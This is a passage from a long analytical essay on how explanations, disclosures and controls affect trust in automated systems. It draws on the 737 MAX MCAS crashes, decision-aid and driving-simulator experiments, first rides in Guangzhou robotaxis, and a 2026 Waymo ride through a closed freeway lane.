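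But the first crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, although Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. Both crews pulled back on the column within about three seconds, but recognising a runaway stabilizer was much harder. A typical runaway is continuous, while MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and could start again five seconds later. KNKT thought the shaking column might also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel.

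The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, explains how Boeing missed this. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement that MCAS would cause, but not the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to recognise, while the airline crews also faced a stall warning, disagreeing instruments and several checklists that might apply. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly allowed for how so many alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its chairman stressed that the report did not analyse what the accident pilots had done, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The report is therefore strong evidence against Boeing's assumption, but it does not settle how well the crews performed.

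Ethiopian Airlines 302 is a harder case for both sides. It took off four months after the FAA ordered a flight manual change to cover this failure, and Barshi and colleagues write that its crew "supposedly knew about MCAS". A faulty left sensor set off the same sequence. After two activations, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the nose was still trimmed too far down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim moved again, which suggests someone had turned it back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

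Knowing the procedure was evidently not enough here, and the procedure itself may have been part of the problem. The president of a pilots' union later testified that an FAA official had told airlines and unions in April 2019 that nobody had validated the checklist since 1967, and had raised concerns about the effort needed to trim by hand. Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause. Flightradar24 noted that the NTSB and its French counterpart took the unusual step of publishing separate comments on the Ethiopian report.

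One crew survived without knowing about MCAS, and another crashed although they had probably been told about it, so knowing about the system was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. KNKT makes the more modest claim that knowing about it would have saved the Lion Air crew time and improved their chances. This seems right, though three flights are too few to say by how much.

### Whom the pilots stopped trusting

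American pilots learned about MCAS from notices that Boeing and the FAA sent in the second week after the Lion Air crash. The notices led them to check their manuals, and they found that none explained the system, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Pilots Maintain Boeing Never Warned of System Linked to 737 Crash* (2018). American Airlines and Southwest said Boeing had not told them either, FlightGlobal reported.

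In De Boer and Dekker's survey, most pilots said that a surprise in their own cockpit had not changed their trust. The 737 MAX pilots' unions, by contrast, objected to what Boeing had kept from them, whether or not their members had ever had trouble with the aircraft. In the Anchorage Daily News' *Pilots unions criticize Boeing for withholding safety information* (2018), Jon Weaks, president of the Southwest pilots' union, said it was wrong to make pilots responsible for an aircraft with systems they had not been told about.

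Weaks also said he was satisfied that pilots had finally received the correct information. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, still had doubts. "Now I have to wonder what else is there?" he said in FOX 4's *Pilots says Boeing didn't disclose jet's new control feature*. Describing MCAS could resolve Weaks's complaint without answering Tajer's question. Someone who knows that a car fails in fog can limit their distrust to foggy days, but Tajer had learned that the manual was incomplete and could not tell which other parts of the aircraft this affected.

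By the following June, the distrust extended to the regulator, the FAA. Daniel Carey, president of Tajer's union, testified at a *Hearing of the House Subcommittee on Aviation* (2019) that Boeing's engineers had made significant improvements to the software, many of which his pilots had demanded. He was less sure about the new training. He called the failure to disclose MCAS a "huge error of omission" and spoke of a "global aviation crisis of trust". He also asked whether the FAA was independent enough of manufacturers to audit their designs.

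By then Carey had more confidence in the software than in the company and the agency that had approved it. Boeing later said that the revised MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, that it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots could always override it with the control column. These changes address the fault in the software, but they don't give pilots a new way to check whether a future manual is complete.

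These are the views of union leaders, whose job is to press manufacturers and regulators on their members' behalf. The views show what the unions objected to, but not how many pilots shared them or for how long.

### What passengers could do about it

Passengers' options depend on whom they distrust. Those who distrust the software can avoid the MAX, and those who distrust Boeing can try to avoid all its aircraft. Those who distrust the FAA have few options, because the agency also certifies other manufacturers' aircraft. The NTSB was concerned that manufacturers might have made similar assumptions about pilots when assessing other models, and recommended that the FAA require them to check. Switching to another model would protect a passenger from MCAS, but not necessarily from the effects of such assumptions.

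Passengers' behaviour is also weak evidence of their trust. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, when nobody could choose or refuse to fly on it. After that, a person who distrusted it might still board one without noticing the model, or because an alternative flight was too expensive. A survey about willingness to fly avoids that problem, but people can say they would refuse without paying for another ticket.

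Passengers mostly have to rely on a regulator's approval of the aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The staff concluded that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair.

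## Experiments that tell users why an automated aid makes mistakes

The 737 MAX flights cannot show how much an explanation would have changed the pilots' trust, because the crews also differed in skill, workload and luck. Experiments come closer by giving one group a reason for a machine's mistakes, giving another group none, and keeping the rest of the task the same. Most of these experiments use a decision aid, a program that recommends an answer and leaves the final choice to the person. The participants are therefore like operators with little at stake, since they can overrule the machine whenever they like and lose little if they are wrong.

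### The camouflaged soldier

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. An automated aid helped the students decide whether each slide of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, showed a camouflaged soldier.

The students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it, even if it was reliable. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

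A strong reaction to errors is partly reasonable. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) likewise found that each failure lowered people's trust by more than each success raised it. Suppose a person expects an aid to be right 95% of the time, about as firmly as if they had seen it get 19 answers right and one wrong. One more correct answer should raise their estimate to 95.2%, while one more error should lower it to 90.5%. The students at Cameron University do seem to have overreacted, though, since they came to distrust aids that were reliable.

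It is less obvious why explaining the errors should undo this. An aid that searches for human outlines might mistake the shadow of a tree for a soldier. A student who knows this can see a false alarm as an understandable mistake, and may expect the aid to do well on slides without shadows. That expectation is justified only if shadows cause most of the errors, and it helps only if the student can tell which slides have misleading shadows. (Fog, in the earlier robotaxi example, met both conditions.) The student also can't learn from the explanation how often the aid errs, since it would be equally true if the aid mistook shadows for soldiers on one slide in fifty or on one in three.

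Calibrating trust is different from raising it. Calibrated trust goes up for a good aid and down for a poor one, or up on the cases an aid handles well and down on the rest. An experiment that uses only a reliable aid that people have come to distrust can't show whether an explanation calibrates trust or only raises it, because any increase in trust will look like better calibration. The Cameron University studies could show this because some of the trust was undeserved.

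### Mistakes that no person would make

Some errors damage trust more than others. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson tested whether people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they find easy. Their participants also searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In another, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones, and the errors on easy trials were either misses or false alarms.

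In both experiments, people who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult ones. They also performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

This reaction would make sense if the aid were a person. Suppose nine in ten human spotters are good at the job. A good spotter misses an obvious soldier 1% of the time and a well-hidden one 30% of the time, while a poor spotter misses them 20% and 60% of the time. If a spotter misses a well-hidden soldier, the chance that the spotter is good falls only from 90% to 82%. If the spotter misses an obvious one, it falls to 31%. Missing an obvious soldier is much stronger evidence of a poor spotter because almost anyone who can find hidden soldiers can also find obvious ones.

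A machine may not find the same cases easy and hard as people do. A program that looks for small irregularities in foliage might find a hidden soldier but miss one standing on a road. If good and poor programs miss the soldier on the road equally often, that miss is no evidence of how well this program finds soldiers in foliage.

It is still sometimes right to infer from an error on an easy task that a machine is generally incompetent. The error may come from a part that every other task depends on, such as a misaligned camera. Someone who doesn't know how the machine works can't rule this out, so it is reasonable for them to lose some trust in it until they learn more. Easy cases can also make up most of the job, so a car that cannot recognise a parked lorry in daylight is dangerous however well it performs at night.

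An aid that makes mistakes on easy trials can be more useful to an operator than an equally accurate aid that makes fewer of them. Suppose a person judges 100 slides, half easy and half hard, and gets 49 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones right. One aid gets 40 of each right, and another gets 49 of the easy ones and 31 of the hard ones. Both aids score 80, but if the person decides the easy slides alone and follows the aid on the hard ones, they will score 89 with the first aid and 80 with the second. The participants in the 2006 experiments lost some of this benefit because they disagreed with the aid on the difficult trials, where they most needed it.

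People can learn to divide the work this way. In three experiments from 2022, a group including Sloane, Donkin and Newell told participants how accurate the algorithm was and let them find out how good they were at the task. Participants then tended to ignore the algorithm when the task was easier and rely on it when the task was harder. They needed to know their own ability as well as trust the algorithm, which fits earlier findings that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

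### Telling people where an AI system is weak

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy does not always help. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a study in which people looked for cancer with the help of AI. Those who were told how accurate the AI was relied on it too much and performed worse. They were also more inclined to say that cancer was present.

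An overall figure might fail because it is the same for every case. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared it with information that changed from case to case. They asked 272 adults in the United States to guess whether Californians in a 2018 survey earned more or less than $80,000, using facts such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice profiles, each participant judged 40 more for a bonus of up to $4, and found out after every answer whether it was right. A control group of 53 worked alone. Everyone else saw predictions from an AI model that was right on 32 of the 40 profiles, in one of four versions:

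- the prediction alone
- the prediction, after an introduction explaining that the AI was right 80% of the time
- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it
- the prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people.

Behzad and colleagues produced the last figure by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. These were hard to predict, and the second model was right only 66% of the time. The researchers also chose the profiles so that, for half of the AI's errors, the confidence and accuracy figures were low and so useful as a warning. For the other half, the figures were high and misleading.

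The table shows how the extra information changed the odds that a participant would follow the AI, compared with seeing the prediction alone. The numbers come from the study's regressions, which adjust for age and practice scores. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, useful warning available | AI wrong, figures misleading |
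|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times* | 1.3 times* |
| Confidence in each prediction | 2.1 times | 0.61 times | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 times | 0.55 times | 1.9 times |

The overall figure seems to have raised trust without calibrating it. People followed the AI somewhat more often, by about the same factor whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions could be chance. The case-by-case figures did better, roughly doubling the odds of following a correct prediction and cutting the odds of following an error that came with a warning. But they also made people more likely to follow errors that came without a warning. The main task included only eight errors, so each of the last two columns is based on about four profiles, and the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

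The scores are consistent with this. Participants without AI help got 78.0% right, those who saw only the prediction got 79.0%, and those who also learned the AI's overall accuracy got 79.6%. Participants shown confidence figures got 82.5%, and those shown the accuracy for similar people got 81.5%, both slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by copying every prediction. Behzad and colleagues suggest that the accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the difference in compliance was not significant, and the confidence group scored higher.

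This study can add only so much to the question of explanations, because participants learned when the AI was weak but not why. The second model could in principle show which facts about a person tended to lead to errors, but the researchers feared that this would overwhelm participants and showed only a percentage. A second limit is that the groups did not differ significantly when asked afterwards how far they trusted the AI or whether it knew its own limits. The information changed participants' behavior without clearly changing their answers, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the effect.

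In the skin-lesion study described earlier, Ventura and colleagues found that people who learned about the AI's limitations reported more trust in its individual predictions than people who received the least information, with averages of 73 and 67 out of 100. This is surprising because learning about a system's limitations is a reason for caution. Perhaps people took the candour as a sign that the developers knew their system well.

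This also complicates the finding that the disclosure affected calibration. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and each of six benchmarks of the system's performance. For case-by-case trust, the disclosure made a significant difference on three of them. But if everyone's trust rises by six points, it gets closer to benchmarks that were well above it and further from those that were below it, so a smaller distance does not show that people had learned to tell good predictions from bad ones.

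The set of 15 cases that participants happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in the distance between their case-by-case trust and the benchmarks, while the introductions they had read beforehand accounted for about 3%. Part of the variation between sets arose because the AI's accuracy differed between them, so the distance would vary even if everyone's trust stayed at 70. The sets accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

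### Explanations as a signal of competence

People in the soldier experiments may have treated an explanation as a sign of general competence. After hearing a sensible reason for the machine's mistakes, they may have concluded that somebody understood the machine, and so trusted it more on every task. This inference often works with human experts, because a person who can explain a mistake usually knows the subject. The same habit of judging machines like people may also explain why easy errors lower trust.

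Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object to explanations that developers add after the fact to an opaque system. Such explanations often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, they argue, the original would no longer be opaque or need an explainer. So the imitation must differ from the original somewhere, or at least nobody knows whether it does. Yet these explanations are meant to make users trust the system. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes, so that people can rely on its record without understanding how it works.

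*Trusting the Tool* (2026) sums up the experimental evidence on AI advice more favourably. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. People get evidence about the answer from an explanation they can check, but otherwise they learn mostly that the system can produce explanations.

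The reply to the critics is that telling people when a system fails has a different effect from justifying one output. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100 and gives equally convincing reasons for its right and wrong answers. A person who reads one of these reasons should still put the chance that the aid is right at 80%. Now suppose the aid gives no reasons but shows a warning on ten of its wrong answers and eight of its right ones. It is then right in 72 of the 82 cases without a warning (88%) and in eight of the 18 cases with one (44%). Unlike the reasons, even these crude warnings help a person tell which answers are more likely to be right.

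I find no conflict between this reply and most of what Afroogh and colleagues propose.

Such a warning can be tested against real outcomes by counting how often the system is wrong when the warning appears and when it doesn't. They object to explanations that nobody can test this way. But the misleading figures in Behzad and colleagues' study show that information about failures must also be accurate. People who have learned to look for a warning may stop checking when none appears.

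### People who cannot overrule the machine

Participants in the soldier, target-detection and income experiments made the final decision themselves, so they could follow the machine in some cases and overrule it in others. A robotaxi passenger can only decide whether to book another ride, and that one decision covers many situations, some of which the passenger can't foresee.

Some remedies also depend on having control. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This only works for someone who has enough information to form a view and enough control to change the outcome. A passenger looking at a phone when the car brakes has neither. The passenger also can't easily check an explanation on the screen, so the explanation is more likely to make the car seem competent in general.

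Easy mistakes matter more to people who have no control over the machine. Of the two aids that each scored 80, the one that made easy mistakes helped the operator more, because the operator could correct them. If nobody corrects the machine, both aids are wrong on 20 slides, and the easy mistakes do as much harm as the hard ones. A cyclist who sees a robotaxi fail at something simple is right to treat that failure as a danger in itself, even though the robotaxi may not be bad at everything.

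The stakes were also lower than on a street. In the income study, a wrong answer cost part of a small bonus. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found that people partly forgive an automation error if it does no harm. On a street, this forgiveness could make people too relaxed about near misses, since the same mistake may injure someone the next time. An error that injures someone may reduce trust much more than the errors in these experiments did, and it is unclear whether an explanation would restore that trust.

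Ventura and colleagues found higher trust after a disclosure of limitations. This suggests that a company could gain trust by admitting a weakness, even if the admission helped no one avoid harm. But the participants had no lesion of their own at stake, and the researchers who informed them had no product to defend.

Third parties usually get no explanation. They are most like the students who saw the aid make errors, never learned why, and came to distrust even reliable aids. But those students also saw the aid's successes, while a pedestrian may hardly notice the hundreds of robotaxis that pass without trouble and remember the one that stopped on the crossing.

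## Experiments with passengers: explanations, wrong explanations and a way to intervene

A passenger who doubts the machine cannot overrule it, unlike the participants in most of the experiments with automated aids. Several research groups have tested what might help such passengers, such as a spoken explanation or a button to press. Nearly all of these tests used simulators or videos, so participants who trusted the car too much were in no serious danger. The main exceptions are rides in real robotaxis in Guangzhou.

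### Explaining before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan, a real Nissan with screens around it. The paper calls them drivers, but the researchers told them that they could not take the wheel once the automation was on, so they were in effect passengers. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and three unexpected things happened on each drive. The drives differed in what the car told them:

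- nothing
- an explanation seven seconds before it acted, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- an explanation within a second after it acted
- an explanation in advance, followed by a request for permission, which the participant could refuse.

Participants trusted the car significantly more when it explained itself in advance than on each of the other three drives. But the average trust rating for the two drives with explanations and no request for permission did not differ significantly from the rating for the drive without explanations. The test statistics imply that the four conditions accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings, after allowing for differences between people. For anxiety the figure was about 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

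Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, compared the car to a friend who is running late. In Thomas's *Are you ready to trust a self-driving car?*, he said that a friend who calls ahead loses less trust than one who apologises afterwards, and may even gain some. He was surprised that anxiety did not fall as trust rose. One possible reason is that participants' anxiety was already low, averaging 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and so had little room to fall.

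The events on the drives also differed. The drive with late explanations included a truck that had stopped abruptly, while the drive with early ones included an oversized vehicle that the car slowed down behind. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from these events rather than the timing of the explanations.

Even if the timing effect is real, it applies mostly to manoeuvres the car can plan. At 50 km/h, a car covers nearly 100 metres in seven seconds. It can announce a detour seven seconds ahead, but not an emergency stop for a child who runs out from behind a van. It also cannot warn passengers that it is about to mistake a plastic bag for a child. Passengers are most likely to want an explanation for sudden events like these, but the car can usually explain them only afterwards, when explanations seem to help least.

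Explaining every event can also disrupt passengers. In *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode as passengers in virtual reality while they watched the road or used a phone. One version of the car's voice spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how much the event mattered and what the passenger was doing. Participants found the selective voice more appropriate and much less disruptive, but trusted the two about equally.

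### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation error is a wrong statement by a system about what it is doing or why, even if the action is right. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) studied such errors by keeping the driving the same and changing only the car's explanations. They showed 232 people in the United States, many of them students, online videos, each 10 to 30 seconds long, of a simulated car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The researchers intended the driving to be faultless, and they later dropped three of the 27 scenes because the driving in them had faults.

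Each participant watched nine scenes in three versions. In the accurate version, the car's voice and dashboard might report that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In the version with a wrong reason, they would report that it was braking for a cyclist, and in the version with both a wrong reason and a wrong action, that it was merging right because of a cyclist. After each clip, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rather rely on it or take control in that situation.

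| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between the columns are statistically significant. People unsurprisingly disliked wrong explanations, but they also thought the car drove worse, even though they had watched it drive in exactly the same way.

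This may be reasonable. Suppose a passenger is 95% sure that a car's perception system is good. A good system mislabels 2% of objects, and a bad one mislabels 20%. If the voice reports the labels that the steering software uses, one wrong label should reduce the passenger's confidence to about 66%. If a separate program produces the words, and its errors are unrelated to the quality of the perception system, confidence should stay at 95%. A passenger who finds these two designs equally likely should end up at about 80%, assuming that wrong labels are equally common in both. Passengers usually can't find out which design their car uses, so some loss of confidence is reasonable.

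It is harder to judge whether the drop in trust in Kaufman and colleagues' study was too large. Two-thirds of the explanations were wrong by design, and seeing the same scene three times drew attention to the wording. Passengers might lose much less trust in a car that misdescribes something once a month.

Every rating fell further when the car announced a wrong action as well as a wrong reason. When carrying out the announced action would have caused a crash, confidence in the driving was 0.45 points lower and satisfaction 0.46 points lower than when it would have led to something harmless, such as a wrong turn. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The preference for relying on the car did not differ significantly, perhaps because so few people still wanted to rely on it.

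Participants were less comfortable relying on the car in scenes that people rated as more dangerous. But a wrong reason reduced their comfort less in those scenes than in safer ones of similar difficulty. Their comfort in the dangerous scenes may already have been so low that a wrong reason made little difference.

People who trusted automated cars more at the start tended to report more comfort (correlation 0.52) and more confidence in the driving (0.51). These figures use each person's average over all the clips, so they don't show whether prior trust made ratings fall less when the car made an error. A trusting person may simply give every clip a higher score.

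Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants about their trust in automated vehicles in general, before and after the clips. It hardly changed, although each person had heard 18 wrong explanations. The only significant change was that participants felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions. The errors apparently made them think less of the car in the clip but not of automated cars in general. They may have reasoned that researchers had made the videos and that real cars would be different. People who heard the same errors in a real robotaxi could not reason this way.

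### Vague and detailed explanations

A company could avoid many explanation errors by having the car say less. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A transparency paradox?* with 39 people in Oxford, who each took three drives of about four minutes in virtual-reality headsets.

On the vague drive, the car called pedestrians "road users" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". It called a traffic light a "traffic sign" and left out the colour. These words were general enough to hide any mistake in what the car had detected. On the two detailed drives, the car used more specific names. On one of them, one of its 22 explanations was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, for example by calling a pedestrian a cyclist. None of the errors affected the driving.

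| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers gave almost the same scores for safety and anxiety when the explanations were vague as when they were detailed but contained one small error. Omeiza and colleagues had expected people to feel safer with vague explanations. Compared with the single error, frequent errors lowered perceived safety and raised anxiety by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. Passengers wanted to take over significantly more with frequent errors than with vague explanations, but not significantly more than with a single error.

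Good explanations did not significantly lower anxiety in the Michigan study, but bad ones raised it in the Oxford study. The studies used different equipment and events. In both, anxiety was below 3 out of 7 when things went well, so it could rise much more than it could fall.

The vague drive is an example of trust without calibration. A car that calls everything a "vehicle" sounds the same whether it recognises nearly everything around it or only half. Passengers who feel safe in such a car may be right, but the explanations give them no evidence that they are. Omeiza and colleagues argue that different people need different amounts of detail, and that developers could use detailed logs to improve the car's perception. This seems sensible for harmless errors such as calling a car a van, but it leaves passengers dependent on the company to notice the serious errors in those logs and fix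 them.

A passenger also has to notice an explanation error before it can affect trust. Kaufman and colleagues' participants could see that the person described as a cyclist was on foot. Someone looking at a phone might miss that, and a blind passenger could not check the explanation by looking at the road.

For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people on Australian roads in groups of two or three. A human drove the van without speaking to them, to imitate an automated vehicle. Participants started with a good deal of what the paper calls "faith" in such vehicles, but before they would trust one, they wanted several layers of information during the ride, preferably by voice.

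This makes accuracy especially important for them. They can feel a car brake hard, but they may have little besides the voice to tell them why. If the voice gave a false but plausible reason, they might trust the car as much as before, while a sighted passenger might trust it less. An experienced human drove the van, so the ride could not test how they would react to a machine's mistakes.

### Permission and optional buttons

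Explanations alone do not enable a passenger to act. Peintner, Manger and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing transparency and control*, treat the amount of detail in a car's explanations as a question of control as well as transparency. Other researchers have given passengers a way to intervene.

In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti put 36 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a driverless car. They took three drives: one with no way to respond, one with buttons for informing the car or intervening, and one with the buttons and explanations. Some participants heard the explanations and others read them. Spoken explanations produced somewhat more trust, but the difference was not significant. Participants generally ranked the drives with buttons above the one without.

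According to Avgousti, the buttons significantly raised trust among participants who viewed them positively. But this result comes from comparing people who liked the buttons with people who didn't, and the experiment could not assign anyone to like them. Participants who were comfortable with automation trusted the car more and pressed the buttons less. They may also have been more likely to speak well of the buttons, in which case their trust would have been higher with or without the buttons.

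A button might raise passengers' trust because they use it and see the car respond, or because they know they could use it. In the second case, trust should rise even among people who never press it. The Delft results slightly favor the second explanation, because participants who liked the buttons trusted the car more and pressed them less often. However, the difference in presses was not significant, and comfort with automation could account for it.

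For comparison, participants had to use their control every time on the drive where the Michigan car asked permission. Their trust ratings were no higher than for the drive without explanations, and lower than when the car explained itself in advance and went ahead without asking. They also thought it less intelligent. Du and colleagues suggest that a car that asks may seem unable to decide for itself, or that the constant decisions may have been a burden.

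When the Michigan participants ranked all four drives by trust at the end, however, they put the drive with permission about level with the one with advance explanations, and above the other two. The ranking form described each drive in only a few words, such as "No information provided", so people may have been ranking the idea of having a say, which they liked better than the experience. Together with the Delft results, this somewhat supports the view that people like to have a control available but don't much want to use it, though none of these experiments directly compared having a control with using it.

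A direct test would give one group of passengers a working button, a second group a button that secretly does nothing, and a third group no button. If the first two groups trusted the car equally, and more than the third, the presence of the button would be enough to explain the effect. That would be a problem for calibration, because a dummy button would raise passengers' trust without making the ride safer.

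A working button could justify more trust, but only if passengers press it at the right times. Avgousti was concerned that they would intervene unnecessarily, which can slow traffic or create a new hazard. If one in 50 strange manoeuvres comes from a real fault, a passenger who stops the car after every strange manoeuvre will interrupt a working car 49 times for each fault. If the car stops in a traffic lane, a cyclist behind it bears part of the risk.

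On the other hand, a working button would make explanations more useful, because a passenger who knew that the car fails in fog could press the button to pull over safely when fog came down.

### First rides in real robotaxis

Participants in the Guangzhou studies rode in real traffic. For *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues recruited 30 people who had never ridden in an automated vehicle. In late 2023, each took a 40-minute, 15-kilometre ride without a safety driver in a commercial robotaxi run by the Chinese company Pony.ai. Two experimenters rode along, and the researchers avoided rush hour.

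Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to use and pay for such rides rose significantly only among men. The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase could come from passengers answering the same questions twice or wanting to please the experimenters in the car. All the rides went smoothly, and Wang and colleagues note that real failures, or riding alone, might have produced different results.

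One smooth ride is good evidence that the car can handle ordinary traffic, which many first-time riders may have doubted, but it should hardly reassure someone who was worried about rare crashes. Suppose a good robotaxi crashes once in a million kilometres and a bad one once in 100,000. A 15-kilometre ride ends without a crash 99.9985% of the time in the good car and 99.985% of the time in the bad one, so a passenger learns almost nothing from a safe ride about which car it was.

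In a later paper, *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 30 first-time riders say what they were thinking and rate their trust every two minutes during the ride. Trust went up and down in 16 riders, rose in 11, stayed the same in two and fell in one. A single rating at the end would have missed most of these changes.

Riders said their trust rose when the car drove cautiously and smoothly, for instance by keeping its distance or giving way to pedestrians. It fell when the car did something they had not expected. One rider lost trust because the car did not slow down on a hill, and another because of a lane change that seemed "very incomprehensible". A third complained that it had cut across a bus's path at a junction. Sudden braking startled others, but they said they expected it from a robotaxi and their trust had not changed.

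Cutting across a bus may well have been dangerous, but the lane change could have been correct for a reason the rider couldn't see. The paper does not report an independent judgment of each manoeuvre, so we can't tell how often trust fell for a good reason. Smoothness is also an imperfect guide to safety. One rider pointed out that a cautious car is not necessarily a safe one, and that some situations call for a more assertive manoeuvre.

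Riders also used the screen in the cabin, which showed what the car had detected and where it planned to go. One rider trusted the car more after a small motorcycle appeared on the screen, and began to watch the screen again when traffic got complicated. But more than half of the comments about the screen were negative, and several riders objected that it showed bicycles and tricycles in the same way. Vague labels of this kind hid errors in Oxford without making people feel safer, while some riders in Guangzhou noticed the vagueness and saw it as a shortcoming.

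These findings come from young adults, averaging about 25 years old, who had agreed to spend 40 minutes in a driverless car. *Human Factors* has since published another on-road study, *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxi During First Ride* (2026), which examines how trust develops over a first ride and how the rider, the system's design and the traffic affect it. Regular passengers, however, will eventually see more of a car's faults and may get used to them.

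### Ratings and calibration

The Michigan, Oxford and online experiments have the same limitation as tests that use only a reliable aid. The car drove well throughout, so any increase in trust looks like better calibration. The same explanations might have raised trust just as much in a car that ran red lights.

Ratings can still show the effect of a change in wording when the driving stays the same. Kaufman and colleagues used them this way, and their central result does not depend on knowing how much trust the car deserved. To study calibration, they would also have had to vary the driving.

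Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, suggests varying the quality of a car's advice separately from the quality of its driving. Suppose people who get no explanations rate a good car 5 out of 7 and a poor one 4. If explanations raise these scores to 6 and 5, people like both cars more but are no better at telling them apart. If the scores become 5.5 and 3, people distinguish the cars better. An experiment with only the good car would make the first kind of explanation look better, because it raises that car's score by one point instead of half a point.

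Feng also warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore people's acceptance before the driving has improved. Feng therefore considers later behaviour, such as whether people delegate the same task again and how closely they watch the car, stronger evidence than favourable ratings. Feng focuses mainly on cars whose drivers may have to take over, so there is plenty of behaviour to observe.

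Passengers have fewer choices, but they can look up from a phone, press a button if there is one, or decide not to book again. Simulators can record the first two but are much less suited to the third, because researchers pay people to complete a fixed set of drives. A participant in Michigan who stopped trusting the car after the first drive was still expected to take the other three and could not choose another form of transport.

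## Robotaxis that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026

Elliot Slade, unlike the paid participants in Michigan, was free to stop riding after a driverless car frightened him. On the night of May 18, 2026, he and his fiancée were going home to San Francisco in a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet. On Highway 101, the car drove through cones and sped down a closed lane. At least twelve other Waymos entered closed stretches of freeway that spring, and more did in the autumn, after the company had installed a fix.

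### The ride on Highway 101

Johns (2026) reports in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* that the couple had been on the freeway for about five minutes when they reached the roadworks. The car first tried to merge into other lanes. In *20 seconds of terror* (2026), Slade says he expected it to pull over, but it accelerated down the construction lane for about 20 seconds. He put its speed at 70 mph and could see signs, lights, police and what he took to be trucks.

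A highway patrol car chased them. Slade and his fiancée heard repeated shouts of "Stop Waymo" but had no way to stop the robotaxi. It eventually took an exit and stopped in a residential neighborhood.

At such a moment, a Waymo passenger can press a button to request that the car pull over. But the car chooses where to stop using the same software that has just misjudged the road. Moneywise's *‘We’re going to die right here in the Waymo’* notes that a passenger can also call a human representative during the ride. Slade seems to have tried calling. "No one was picking up," he said in an interview that The Washington Times (2026) quoted. He also said he couldn't jump into the driver's seat or even open the door. The press accounts don't mention the button.

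Help by phone may be too slow for this kind of failure. An earlier passenger, whose Waymo kept driving in circles, said the problem took five to seven minutes to solve, according to Fortune's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (2025). If Slade's estimates are right, his car covered about 600 metres of closed lane in 20 seconds.

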